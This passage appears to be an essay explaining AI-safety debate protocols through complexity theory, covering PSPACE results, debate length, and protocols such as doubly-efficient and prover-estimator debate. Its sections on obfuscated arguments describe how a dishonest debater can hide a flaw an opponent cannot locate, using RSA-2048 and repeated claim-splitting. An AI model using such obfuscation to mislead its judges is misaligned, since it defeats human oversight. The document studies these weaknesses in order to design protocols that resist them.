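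Bowkis and colleagues expect explanations to become harder to follow as AI systems improve. An argument about the safety of a very capable system might depend on concepts that people lack, or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. A human judge would then have no way to tell whether the argument was correct, even if it was short.

A judge can rarely use complexity theory to tell which of these situations they are in. Its results about coNP concern infinite families of problems, and a particular unsatisfiable formula may well have a short refutation, as the formula with all eight clauses on three variables does. A critic's silence is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is unprovable.

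### Judges with better tools

A flaw that has no certificate for one judge may be easy to prove to a judge with more computing power. For example, a formula with 30 variables has about a billion possible assignments. If they all fail, a person with a laptop can confirm this within minutes and refute the claim "this formula is satisfiable", while a person with only a pencil cannot.

The objection holds for many individual flaws, and is a good reason to give judges calculators, test environments and search tools. But these tools don't remove the limit, because NP is defined by how the work grows with the size of the problem. With 300 variables, trying every assignment is infeasible on a laptop as well as by hand.

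A more powerful tool would let a single critique prove more flaws. If the judge has a solver that works as an oracle for 3-SAT, one query refutes a false claim of satisfiability. The weakness that no patch repairs also becomes provable, because the critic can name the weakness and the judge can ask the solver whether any patch works. Exact counts probably still can't be checked, given Toda's theorem. The solver also moves part of the oversight problem from the critic to the tool, because the judge has to trust every "no" answer. Only a "yes" can come with an assignment to check.

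Sometimes a critic can't prove a flaw because nobody has made the necessary measurement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light. No amount of computation on the existing evidence would have given a critic a decisive objection. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 supplied one, but physicists gave up the aether only after Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people overseeing advanced AI can rely on such slow correction, because a mistaken safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds the error.

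## How further rounds of debate climb the polynomial hierarchy

A critic who finds a serious weakness in a network's defenses has no short way to show that no patch can fix it. But if the designer replies with the best possible patch, the judge can settle the matter by testing that one patch against the weakness.

This debate has three moves. The designer proposes a network x, the critic names a weakness y, and the designer offers a patch z. Let H(q, x, y, z) be 1 if the judge finds that the patch works. A network that can survive every criticism exists exactly when

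there exists an x such that, for every y, there exists a z with H(q, x, y, z) = 1.

The designer's moves correspond to "there exists", because one good choice is enough. The critic's move corresponds to "for every", because the designer has to survive whatever the critic says. Statements of this form define the class Σ₃P, the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues extend the pattern to any number of moves and match each row to a way of training AI systems:

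| Moves | Formula | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| 3 | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) | Σ₃P | three-round games |
| n (fixed) | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | games of variable length |

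In the row for a fixed n, every debate has the same number of moves, say ten, however long the question is. In the last row, the number of moves can grow with the question's length, as long as it stays below some fixed power of that length. A question of 1,000 bits might get 1,000 moves, or a million.

The hierarchy grew out of a question Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer asked in 1972, which was whether a given logical formula is minimal, meaning that no shorter formula is equivalent to it (Fortnow, 2005, *Beyond NP*). A critic who thinks a formula is not minimal can offer a shorter one, but the judge has no known quick way to confirm that the two are equivalent. A second debater can help by looking for an assignment of truth values on which they differ. For example, if the critic offers a as a shorter equivalent of (a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b), the second debater can find no such assignment, because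 both formulas are true exactly when a is true.

Nobody has proved that any two levels of the hierarchy differ. Meyer and Stockmeyer showed that if P equals NP, every level equals P, so a proof that two levels differ would also prove that P and NP differ. Fortnow adds that if the whole hierarchy equals PSPACE, it stops growing at some fixed level. Debates with a fixed number of moves could then settle every question that longer ones can. That longer debates can settle more questions is therefore a conjecture, though a widely held one. The proof that long debates can settle everything in PSPACE does not depend on it.

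### Why long debates reach PSPACE

Theorem 1 of Irving and colleagues states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many moves gives the right answer. Play is optimal when each side always makes its best move against the best possible replies.

Their proof takes two sentences because it relies on the textbook result that every problem in PSPACE has a formula like the one in the last row of the table. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved the general result that machines that alternate between "there exists" and "for all" steps can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that ordinary machines can solve with polynomial memory.

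The argument works by repeatedly halving a very long computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues sketch it in a footnote to *Debate is efficient with your time*. Suppose a program solves the problem with polynomial memory, and Alice claims it answers yes.

1. Call a complete record of the program's state at one moment a snapshot, and let s be its length in bits. Because the program uses polynomial memory, s is polynomial in the length of the question.
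2. Only 2ˢ different snapshots exist. A program that repeated one would loop forever, so a program that halts must finish within 2ˢ steps.
3. Alice claims that 2ˢ steps lead from the starting snapshot to a "yes" snapshot, and states the snapshot at the halfway point. (A program that finishes early just waits.)
4. Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice states the snapshot in the middle of that half, Bob picks again, and so on.
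5. After s rounds, only one step is in dispute. The judge carries out that step and sees whether Alice's two snapshots fit together.

If Alice's original claim is true, she can state the true midpoint every time, and Bob never has a false half to pick. If the claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she states, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a false half each time, and the judge finally catches a step that the program would not have taken.

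With snapshots of 300 bits, the computation can run for 2³⁰⁰ steps, but the debate takes only 300 rounds. Alice writes 300 bits in each round, or 90,000 in all. Chandra and colleagues found that the same relationship holds in general, with an alternating machine taking about s² time to solve a problem that needs memory s.

Debates of polynomial length cannot decide any problem outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins under optimal play using only polynomial memory. It goes through every possible debate in turn, storing only the current one and a few notes on earlier results, which takes exponential time. This argument depends on the limit on length. The rules of checkers set no such limit, and Fortnow reports a 1984 proof that finding the winner on boards of any size is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time.

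Theorem 1 also lets whoever sets up the debate choose the judge. The judge in the halving argument has to know how the program carries out a single step, and a different problem needs a different judge. Human overseers of AI systems, however, have to work with the judgement people actually have. Irving and colleagues also note that halving works only for deterministic simulations. If chance plays a part, there may be no single true midpoint for Alice to state.

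### Counting primes by halving the range

Exact counting probably lies beyond every fixed level of the hierarchy, but a debate can settle an exact count if its length grows with the numbers involved. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to x. Alice states a count for the whole range and then a count for each half. The judge checks that the two counts add up to Alice's total, and Bob picks a half to dispute. They repeat this on the disputed half until it contains a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

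Take the numbers from 0 to 31, which include 11 primes, and suppose Alice claims there are 12.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for its two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 11 | 6 and 6 |
| 16–31 | 6 | 5 | 3 and 3 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 26–27 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 27 | 1 | 0 | |

Alice ends up committed to the claim that 27 is prime. The judge finds that 27 is 3 × 9, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she had to include it in one of the halves, since correct counts for both would have added up to 11. If she had claimed 11 and split it correctly each time, Bob could not have won.

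The debate needs five halvings to get from 32 numbers to one, and 300 halvings to cover all numbers of up to 300 bits. In the larger debate, the judge does 300 additions and one primality test, which can be done in polynomial time. The best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2ⁿᐟ² steps for numbers of n bits, or roughly 2¹⁵⁰ here. So the judge can decide a dispute about a count that neither the judge nor any existing computer could work out. The debaters still have to know the count, and the theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power.

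### An assistant as an oracle

Recursive reward modeling reaches the same levels by training the critic beforehand. With two systems, A₁ and A₂, A₂ proposes an answer x and A₁ responds with assistance y. A person rates how well y helps in judging x, and this rating trains A₁. The person also uses y to rate x, and that rating trains A₂. Leike and colleagues compare this to the formula ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where φ is the person's verdict, and a longer chain of systems to a formula with more alternating quantifiers.

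Vika (2018) announced the paper on LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*, and a commenter asked why assistance should correspond to "for every". Jan Leike replied with the example of an assistant that names the largest weakness in a proposed plan. If the person accepts the plan despite that weakness, no smaller one would have led them to reject it, so the plan passes for every y. This reasoning does not cover an assistant that summarizes a novel's plot. The comparison with alternating quantifiers therefore fits assistants that criticize better than assistants that explain.

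Complexity theory has a second definition of the hierarchy, which fits a trained assistant more directly. Fortnow explains that each level after the first contains the problems that are in NP when the checker can query an oracle for the level below. If the assistant can always tell whether an answer has a valid critique, the person can check an answer with a single query. Finding an answer with no valid critique is then an NP problem with the assistant as the oracle, which puts it on level two. A system that always solves level-two problems can serve as the oracle for level three. Paul Christiano drew the same comparison in the LessWrong discussion but called it loose, because training does not really find the best answer at each stage.

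Leike and colleagues also point out that nearly every formal statement mathematicians care about has a finite number of alternations, which suggests to them that the method could cover a very general range of tasks. This support is weaker than it seems, because a statement with few alternations can still be far out of reach for a judge with limited time. "There are infinitely many primes" has only one alternation (for every n there exists a prime larger than n), but n can be any number, while the polynomial hierarchy limits the length of every move.

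Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, proved that recursive reward modeling can reach PSPACE if the person may consult the model during training. The person sees one snapshot of a long computation and the model's prediction of the final result. They work out the next snapshot, ask the model what result follows from it, and reward the original prediction if the two agree. An optimal model must be right about the last snapshot, because the person can see the result there. It must then be right about the snapshot before that, and so on back to the start. A commenter showed, and Hubinger agreed, that amplification, a closely related method, reaches EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, if the person asks about one memory cell at a time instead of a whole snapshot.

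These proofs require much more of the model than the halving argument does. With 300-bit snapshots, the chain of predictions can have close to 2³⁰⁰ links, whereas a debate would need 300 good moves from each side. An error at any link can spoil every earlier prediction. Even if each link were right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 1,000 links would be free of errors only 37% of the time.

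### What a finished debate proves

In the debate about primes, Bob wins because he picks a half with a false count every time. If he had picked 0–15 in the first round, where Alice's count of 6 is correct, she could have answered truthfully from then on and won with a false total of 12, even though the judge made no mistake. Alice can also lose with a true total. If she correctly claims 11 but carelessly divides it into 5 and 6, both counts are wrong and Bob can win whichever half he picks.

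A debate transcript proves its conclusion only if the losing side played as well as possible. The winner's skill doesn't matter, because a debate protocol must give the honest side a way to win against any opponent, so a liar can win only if the honest side misses a winning reply. A checked critique doesn't depend on skill in this way, because a confirmed flaw is real no matter how poor the search for it was. Some proof systems in which the judge asks random questions have no opponent.

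Irving and colleagues describe a single debate as evidence about the tree of all possible debates. They compare debate to Go, where the best first move depends on every way the game could continue. A spectator cannot examine every continuation, but can learn something about which opening moves were good from one game between strong players. How much the spectator learns depends on how strong the players are.

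Hubinger builds this dependence into a definition. A training method "accesses" a complexity class if the person has some strategy under which every optimal model answers every question in the class correctly. Someone who knew that a model was optimal could trust its answers but might have no way to verify them. Hubinger notes that debate reaches only NP if we count just the problems whose answers a polynomial-time person could verify, so for the levels above NP the person has to trust that the debaters play well.

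Readers of the post disagreed about the value of such results. One argued that nobody can build machines that solve problems outside P in practice. On this view, if PSPACE is larger than P, nobody can build optimal debaters either, so safety arguments about them establish nothing for certain about the systems people will train. Another replied that the results are analogies, in which P stands for the problems the human judge can solve. On that reading, the objection assumes that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is much less plausible.

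The second commenter compared the theorems to a proof that a learning algorithm would converge under ideal conditions, which gives some reason to prefer that algorithm even though the conditions never hold. The commenter found the proof for debate more convincing than Hubinger's proofs, because debaters are supposed to narrow down a disagreement, while nobody expects an assistant to step through the memory of a simulated computer. Hubinger accepted that arguments about optimal models may fail for real ones, and concluded that people need guarantees that hold for models that are not optimal.

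The objection does show that Theorem 1 cannot certify any particular trained system. A judge who wants to rely on a debate needs evidence from outside the transcript that the loser had no better reply. The theorem instead provides a check on the rules of the game. If the rules let a liar win even against a perfect opponent, better training could never fix that.

A debate may also be too short to settle its question. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits this and can defend the admission. For example, in a debate limited to 100 moves about who wins a long game, Alice can say that 100 moves are not enough to settle it. The two then play, with Bob trying to win within the limit and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins in time, Alice was wrong to plead ignorance. This test also depends on both debaters playing well. People would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance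 about everything, but not if Alice confidently answered a question too deep for the debate and Bob failed to show that it was too deep.

### How much of a debate the judge must read

Three hundred rounds are far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ steps, but they are still a lot to read. Theorists studied this problem long before anyone proposed debate for overseeing AI. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995), Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues imagined a voter with time to hear only a few moments of a debate between two candidates. They proved that if the candidates use the right format, the voter can tell with near certainty who won from a few randomly chosen short excerpts. For every problem in PSPACE, the voter reads only a constant number of bits from the debate, however long it is.

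Both sides write their moves in an error-correcting code, in which any two different messages differ in many places, so the voter can catch a badly encoded message by sampling a few places at random. In the last move, one side adds a proof that a judge who had read everything would have ruled in its favor. The voter can check this proof by sampling too, because a false proof has errors in many places. *Alternation in Interaction* (Kiwi, Lund and colleagues, 1995) showed that k-round debates in which the voter reads a constant number of bits correspond to level k of the hierarchy. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* later showed how to make such debates much shorter. If a circuit with s gates can judge the ordinary debate, the version checked by sampling needs only about s bits, apart from logarithmic factors.

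In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyzed debate without the random sampling. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits, across the question and the transcript, that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays optimally. The judge is deterministic but can choose where to look next based on what it has already read.

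The method treats a computation as a circuit of simple gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts the result or names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message, the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, Bob needs 20 bits to name one, so the judge reads 23 bits in all.

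To cover all of PSPACE, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate like the one in Theorem 1. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the calculation that the judge would have done to reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error in it. The judge checks only one gate, instead of reading the whole debate and doing the calculation itself. Because the calculation has polynomial size, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for exactly the problems that debate can efficiently decide. This class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the question.

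No protocol can do much better. Each bit the judge reads has two possible values, so it can lead to one of two next look-ups. With ℓ look-ups, the verdict can therefore depend on fewer than 2^ℓ bits. If the answer can depend on any of n bits in the question, the judge needs about log₂ n look-ups, or 20 for a million bits. The voter in Condon and colleagues' model needs only a constant number because they count the bits it reads from the debate but not those it reads from the question.

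Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 queries are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is, but their own bound supports a somewhat larger number. If judging the debate takes a circuit of n² gates, Bob has to pick one gate out of a trillion, and the judge still reads only 43 bits.

Because the judge reads so little, the result depends even more on Bob. If he overlooks the one bad gate in a trillion, the judge will never look at it. The construction also needs the judge's reasoning written out as a known circuit. This is possible for a primality test, but nobody can do it for a person's sense of whether a summary is fair, so Alice would have no gates to fill in. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems how to handle judges whose workings are hidden and debaters with limited computing power. They also leave open whether debates between real language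 models need as few look-ups as the theory predicts.

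## What changes when the critic has limited computing power

Suppose an AI system answers that 8,051 has no factor between 2 and 90. A valid critique is "83", which the judge can confirm with one division, since 8,051 ÷ 83 = 97. A critic who tries the primes in order finds it on the 23rd attempt. If the number instead has 617 digits and is the product of two primes of about equal length, the judge still needs only one division, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. But a critic who tried the primes in order would never finish. Faster factoring methods exist, but no known method for ordinary computers runs in polynomial time.

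A critic with limited computing power may be unable to find a certificate even when one exists. For example, the question of whether a number has a factor below some bound is in both NP and coNP, because the full list of the number's prime factors proves either answer. The judge can check the list in polynomial time by multiplying the listed numbers together and testing whether each one is prime. A critic with unlimited computing power could therefore expose every wrong answer to such a question, but a real critic may be unable to find the factors.

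A critic exposes a flaw only if, in the time it has, it produces a critique that the judge's procedure V confirms. If a polynomial-time critic could do this for every flawed answer, anyone could find out whether an answer was flawed by running the critic and then V, so the problem would be in P. In strict theory, then, a critic limited to polynomial time cannot help the judge decide problems outside P.

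In practice, such a critic can still save people a great deal of work. It can also know things it could not have worked out from the question. Whoever made the 617-digit number by multiplying two primes can name a factor at once, and a programmer who hid a back door in some code can point to the line.

### What the new 3-SAT algorithms change

The exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was the standard guess about how much harder it is to find a solution to a 3-SAT formula than to check one. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. For any fixed c > 0, they need fewer than 2^(cn) steps on large enough formulas, where n is the number of variables. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

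In principle, a critic could use these algorithms to find critiques. Both count the satisfying assignments of a formula, and a critic that can count them can also find one. It sets the first variable to true and counts again. If no satisfying assignment is left, it sets the variable to false, then moves on to the next variable. A formula with 300 variables takes about 300 counts. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's result also slightly speeds up the search for certificates in general. If a check takes T steps, the search takes 2 to some power steps, where the power grows slightly more slowly than T.

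None of this gives critics a polynomial-time search. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider it still plausible that a weaker hypothesis holds, namely that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power n^(1−ε) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. With a million variables and ε = 0.1, that exponent is about 250,000, so even an algorithm that broke the weaker hypothesis could be too slow to use. The new method also doesn't speed up some other well-known NP problems, such as the traveling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the advantage disappears.

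A critic looking for a satisfying assignment to a formula with, say, 300 variables gets no practical speed-up. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own settings that the algorithm just tries every assignment until the formula has 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) puts the threshold for Anthropic's type of algorithm at at least about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables for general 3-SAT.

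### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

A critic that finds nothing leaves the judge uninformed. A debate can go wrong in a worse way, because a dishonest debater can choose an argument whose flaw the opponent won't be able to find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). In their tests, which used people as debaters and judges and mostly physics questions, dishonest debaters could often build such arguments.

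Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge, without its factors. Bob knows that it has factors, because a fast primality test can show that a number is composite without revealing any of them. Alice claims that it has none. She picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he disputes one, Alice splits that range in the same way. If Bob could always pick a range that contains a factor, he would eventually find a factor of RSA-2048.

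In the debate about counting primes, Bob always picked a half with a false count because he knew the true counts. Here he knows only that the total is wrong. If he has to guess at each of 20 splits, and just one branch leads to the flaw, his chance of reaching it is about one in a million.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe, which needs no cryptography. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She then splits each claim in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and if neither debater knows which of the statements are true, each claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false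 one.

A judge can't reject such arguments just for being long and fragile, because honest arguments can be long and fragile too. If the judge spot-checks 100 of the 1,024 claims, there is a 90% chance that all 100 will be right, as they would be in a sound argument. When Bob lays out a proof that the primality test is reliable, Alice can turn his own complaint against him and reply that the proof must have an error somewhere, though she can't say where. Barnes and Christiano thought an honest debater might answer her by persuading the judge that a mistake in the proof would be easy to find, whereas a factor would not. They saw no such answer in their physics debates, where an expert may sense that an argument is set up in a suspicious way but be unable to justify that feeling to a layperson.

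The problem removes most of the power that long debates seemed to add. Debate reaches PSPACE when the debaters have unlimited computing power, but if they are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano concluded, "we can only trust conclusions in MA". MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, is the class of problems whose yes answers have a short written proof that a judge can check, as in NP, but with the help of coin tosses.

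Barnes and Christiano thought Bob could succeed by choosing branches at random if the argument were small enough for him to cover, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it. Later protocols build on both ideas.

### Writing out the whole argument

A reader of the 2020 post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments first and then quote from each other's. Barnes answered that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved theorems about this kind of debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The honest debater must still win against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

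As in the debate about a circuit of gates, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Here the debaters follow an agreed procedure for settling the question instead of a circuit, such as a list of instructions that calls for human judgement at certain steps. At those steps, Alice writes what she predicts a person would say. If Bob disputes one of these predictions, the judge asks a person.

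Bob can repeat every step himself, so he can find any error Alice makes. For a procedure of T steps, the honest debaters' work is proportional to at most T log T, and the number of questions people are asked does not depend on T. The theorem requires that the judge can look up one part of the record without reading the rest. It also requires cross-examination, in which anyone can question a fresh copy of a debater that has not seen the debate so far. Without these features, a halving debate still works, but the judge's effort grows with the amount of memory the procedure uses. In that debate, Bob can choose the half that contains the error because he can run the whole procedure and see the true midpoint.

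This defeats Alice's argument about RSA-2048. She would have to record a division for every candidate factor to write it out in full, and no polynomial-time debater can write that much. If she leaves the argument unfinished, Bob points to the gap.

The theorem covers only claims with a complete argument of polynomial length that a person could have checked, given enough time. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. When the procedure checks a proposed solution, the theorem assumes the debaters have that solution from the start. It guarantees that a debater who already has a factor of a number can convince the judge with little computation, but not that a debater can find one.

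Brown-Cohen and colleagues also extended the protocol to judgements on which people disagree. In their example, a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one out and estimates that 3/4 of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters whether they see one. Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 3/4.

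Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long procedure. The theorem therefore assumes that if every probability of a human verdict shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by at most Kδ, for some known number K. The judge then accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the procedure. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for small constants, and a version that the researchers checked with the proof assistant Lean uses different constants.

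### Betting on where the flaw is

*Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives up the original attraction of debate, that the debaters could examine one part of an argument too large to write out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to recover it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob now assigns probabilities to the sub-claims instead of looking for the false one, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

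The debate opens with Alice's yes-or-no answer and Bob's probability that the true answer is yes. Alice earns a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more likely Bob thinks her answer is. At each level after that:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
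3. The judge works out what these probabilities imply for the current claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier figure. Alice gains in proportion to the mismatch if she called its direction correctly, and loses if she called it wrongly.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate moves down to it.

At the lowest level, a person judges the last sub-claim, and Alice's score is based on the difference between that verdict and the probability Bob gave. The stakes rise with each level down, so if Bob lies at the top and corrects himself later, he loses more than he gained.

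Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 has no factors, and splits the range of possible values for its smaller prime factor into ten intervals that she considers equally likely to contain it. Bob says that exactly one interval contains the factor, and gives each a 10% chance. This is consistent with his opening estimate that Alice's claim is false, so she gains nothing by comparing the two. She can pick an interval to pursue, but Bob benefits if neither of them knows where the factor is, because his estimate for that interval will most likely be off by only 0.1, and by about 0.01 after the next split.

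The same tactic would let a dishonest Bob defeat some true arguments. Take a correct proof with 100 essential steps. Bob claims that exactly one step is wrong and gives each a 1% chance of being the wrong one. If he were right, the proof would certainly fail, yet Alice can never show that he is off by more than 1% on any step. The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest Alice succeeds only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100. For a majority vote with two-thirds in favor, ρ is 4.

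The main theorem guarantees that an honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim, and whose argument is ρ-stable over d levels, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob limits her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η. This second bound doesn't depend on stability, so when no stable argument is available, the protocol may reject a true answer but still doesn't reward false ones.

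Bob needs a lot of computing power. His size, counted in calls to Alice's strategy, grows with 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. With ten sub-claims, the power of 2 alone is about a billion. The margin η also has to be well below the reward for honesty, which is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and there are three levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is true as questions get longer and the number of sub-claims stays fixed, but the constant factor can be huge.

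The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to build him. It constructs his probabilities through repeated corrections, each of which compares them with the true answers. Nobody has those answers for hard questions, so training would have to find this Bob some other way. His strategy also depends on Alice's, so the result describes a game in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds to it (a Stackelberg equilibrium). The result holds on average over a range of questions, so it gives the debaters an incentive to be right most of the time but does not guarantee that the judge will reach the right verdict on a particular question.

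The first version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper of July 2026 lists them as co-authors.

### Random checks of robust arguments

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice states which of her sub-claims are true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to them or pick one at random to pursue.

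An example with a majority vote shows how a critic with limited computing power can catch a false claim. Alice claims that a modeling assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose she says that two-thirds of the papers do. If her main claim is false, at most half do, so she has misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob, the critic, picks a paper at random from her two-thirds. His chance of picking a misdescribed one is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, which is 1/4, and he doesn't need to know anything about the papers to pick this way. If he repeats the random check 17 times, the chance that he never picks a misdescribed paper is under 1%.

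Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 50 support her. A single misdescribed paper would make her main claim false, so Bob has to check all 50 to be sure of catching a lie. The rules let him refuse, and Alice loses at once if he shows that her argument is this delicate.

Li and colleagues measure this delicacy with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, also written ρ. To compute it, give each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total of all the weights is ρ. Bob picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to these weights. If the conclusion is false, the sub-claims Alice has wrong form such a set, so he hits one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. For 99 papers, the definition gives:

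| Papers Alice says support her | Fewest she must have wrong if her main claim is false | Bob's chance of picking one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

Whether a paper is correct may be too hard for a person to judge. Alice then splits that claim into further sub-claims, and the debate continues until it reaches one that a person can judge directly. If Alice's original answer is wrong and each level has a sensitivity of at most 4, Bob stays on a false claim through three levels with probability at least 1 in 4³ = 64. With 99 sub-claims per split, the full argument ends in 99³ = 970,299 claims. A person reading everything would have to judge all of them, but about 300 independent debates, each ending in one human judgement, catch a false answer 99% of the time. This saving in judgements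 depends on the argument having few levels, because 4ᵈ also grows exponentially with the number of levels d and exceeds a million at ten levels.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works for each individual question. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every time, and a dishonest Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each debate. Honest play is also each side's best strategy whatever the other side does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims. This is much easier than his job in the debates that reach PSPACE, where he must know which half of the argument is false.

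Alice still has to know the answers to her sub-claims, and she cannot establish some true conclusions. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support her, she loses, and so does a mathematician whose correct proof has 99 essential steps. Li and colleagues defend this rule for fuzzy questions, arguing that when people judge papers imprecisely, an argument that one misjudged paper could overturn deserves suspicion. This defense does not apply to mathematics, where arguments that a single error could overturn are normal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the debaters for machine-checked proofs of mathematical sub-claims and using debate for the rest.

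### Why random checking is hard to beat

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose an argument has d levels with a sensitivity of at least ρ at each, and the questions at the bottom are all different. Any method that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ times. For three levels, a sensitivity of 4 and 99% reliability, that is at least 63 times. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the entire argument before asking anything.

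The reason is easiest to see with one level and 99 papers. In one world, all 66 papers that Alice cites support her. In another, 17 of them do not, and her conclusion is false. Alice can say the same things in both worlds, so the judge can tell them apart only by getting a verdict on one of the 17 papers, which could be any 17 of the 66. A judge who asks about one paper therefore can't count on more than about a one in four chance of noticing that the conclusion is false. With more levels, the chances at each level are multiplied together, so the overall chance shrinks.

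The count includes Bob's consultations as well as the judge's, so the bound holds even in doubly efficient debate, where the judge may ask people just one question. Bob gets to that question by going through every step and predicting what a person would say about each, and each prediction counts as a consultation. For the three-level argument he might make 970,299 of them. No protocol can eliminate this work, though it can move the work from people to an AI system that imitates them.

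The bound applies to a particular way of breaking down the claim. If Alice can find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, ρ falls and so does the number of consultations. For example, she might replace a narrow majority of papers with several large trials that mostly agree.

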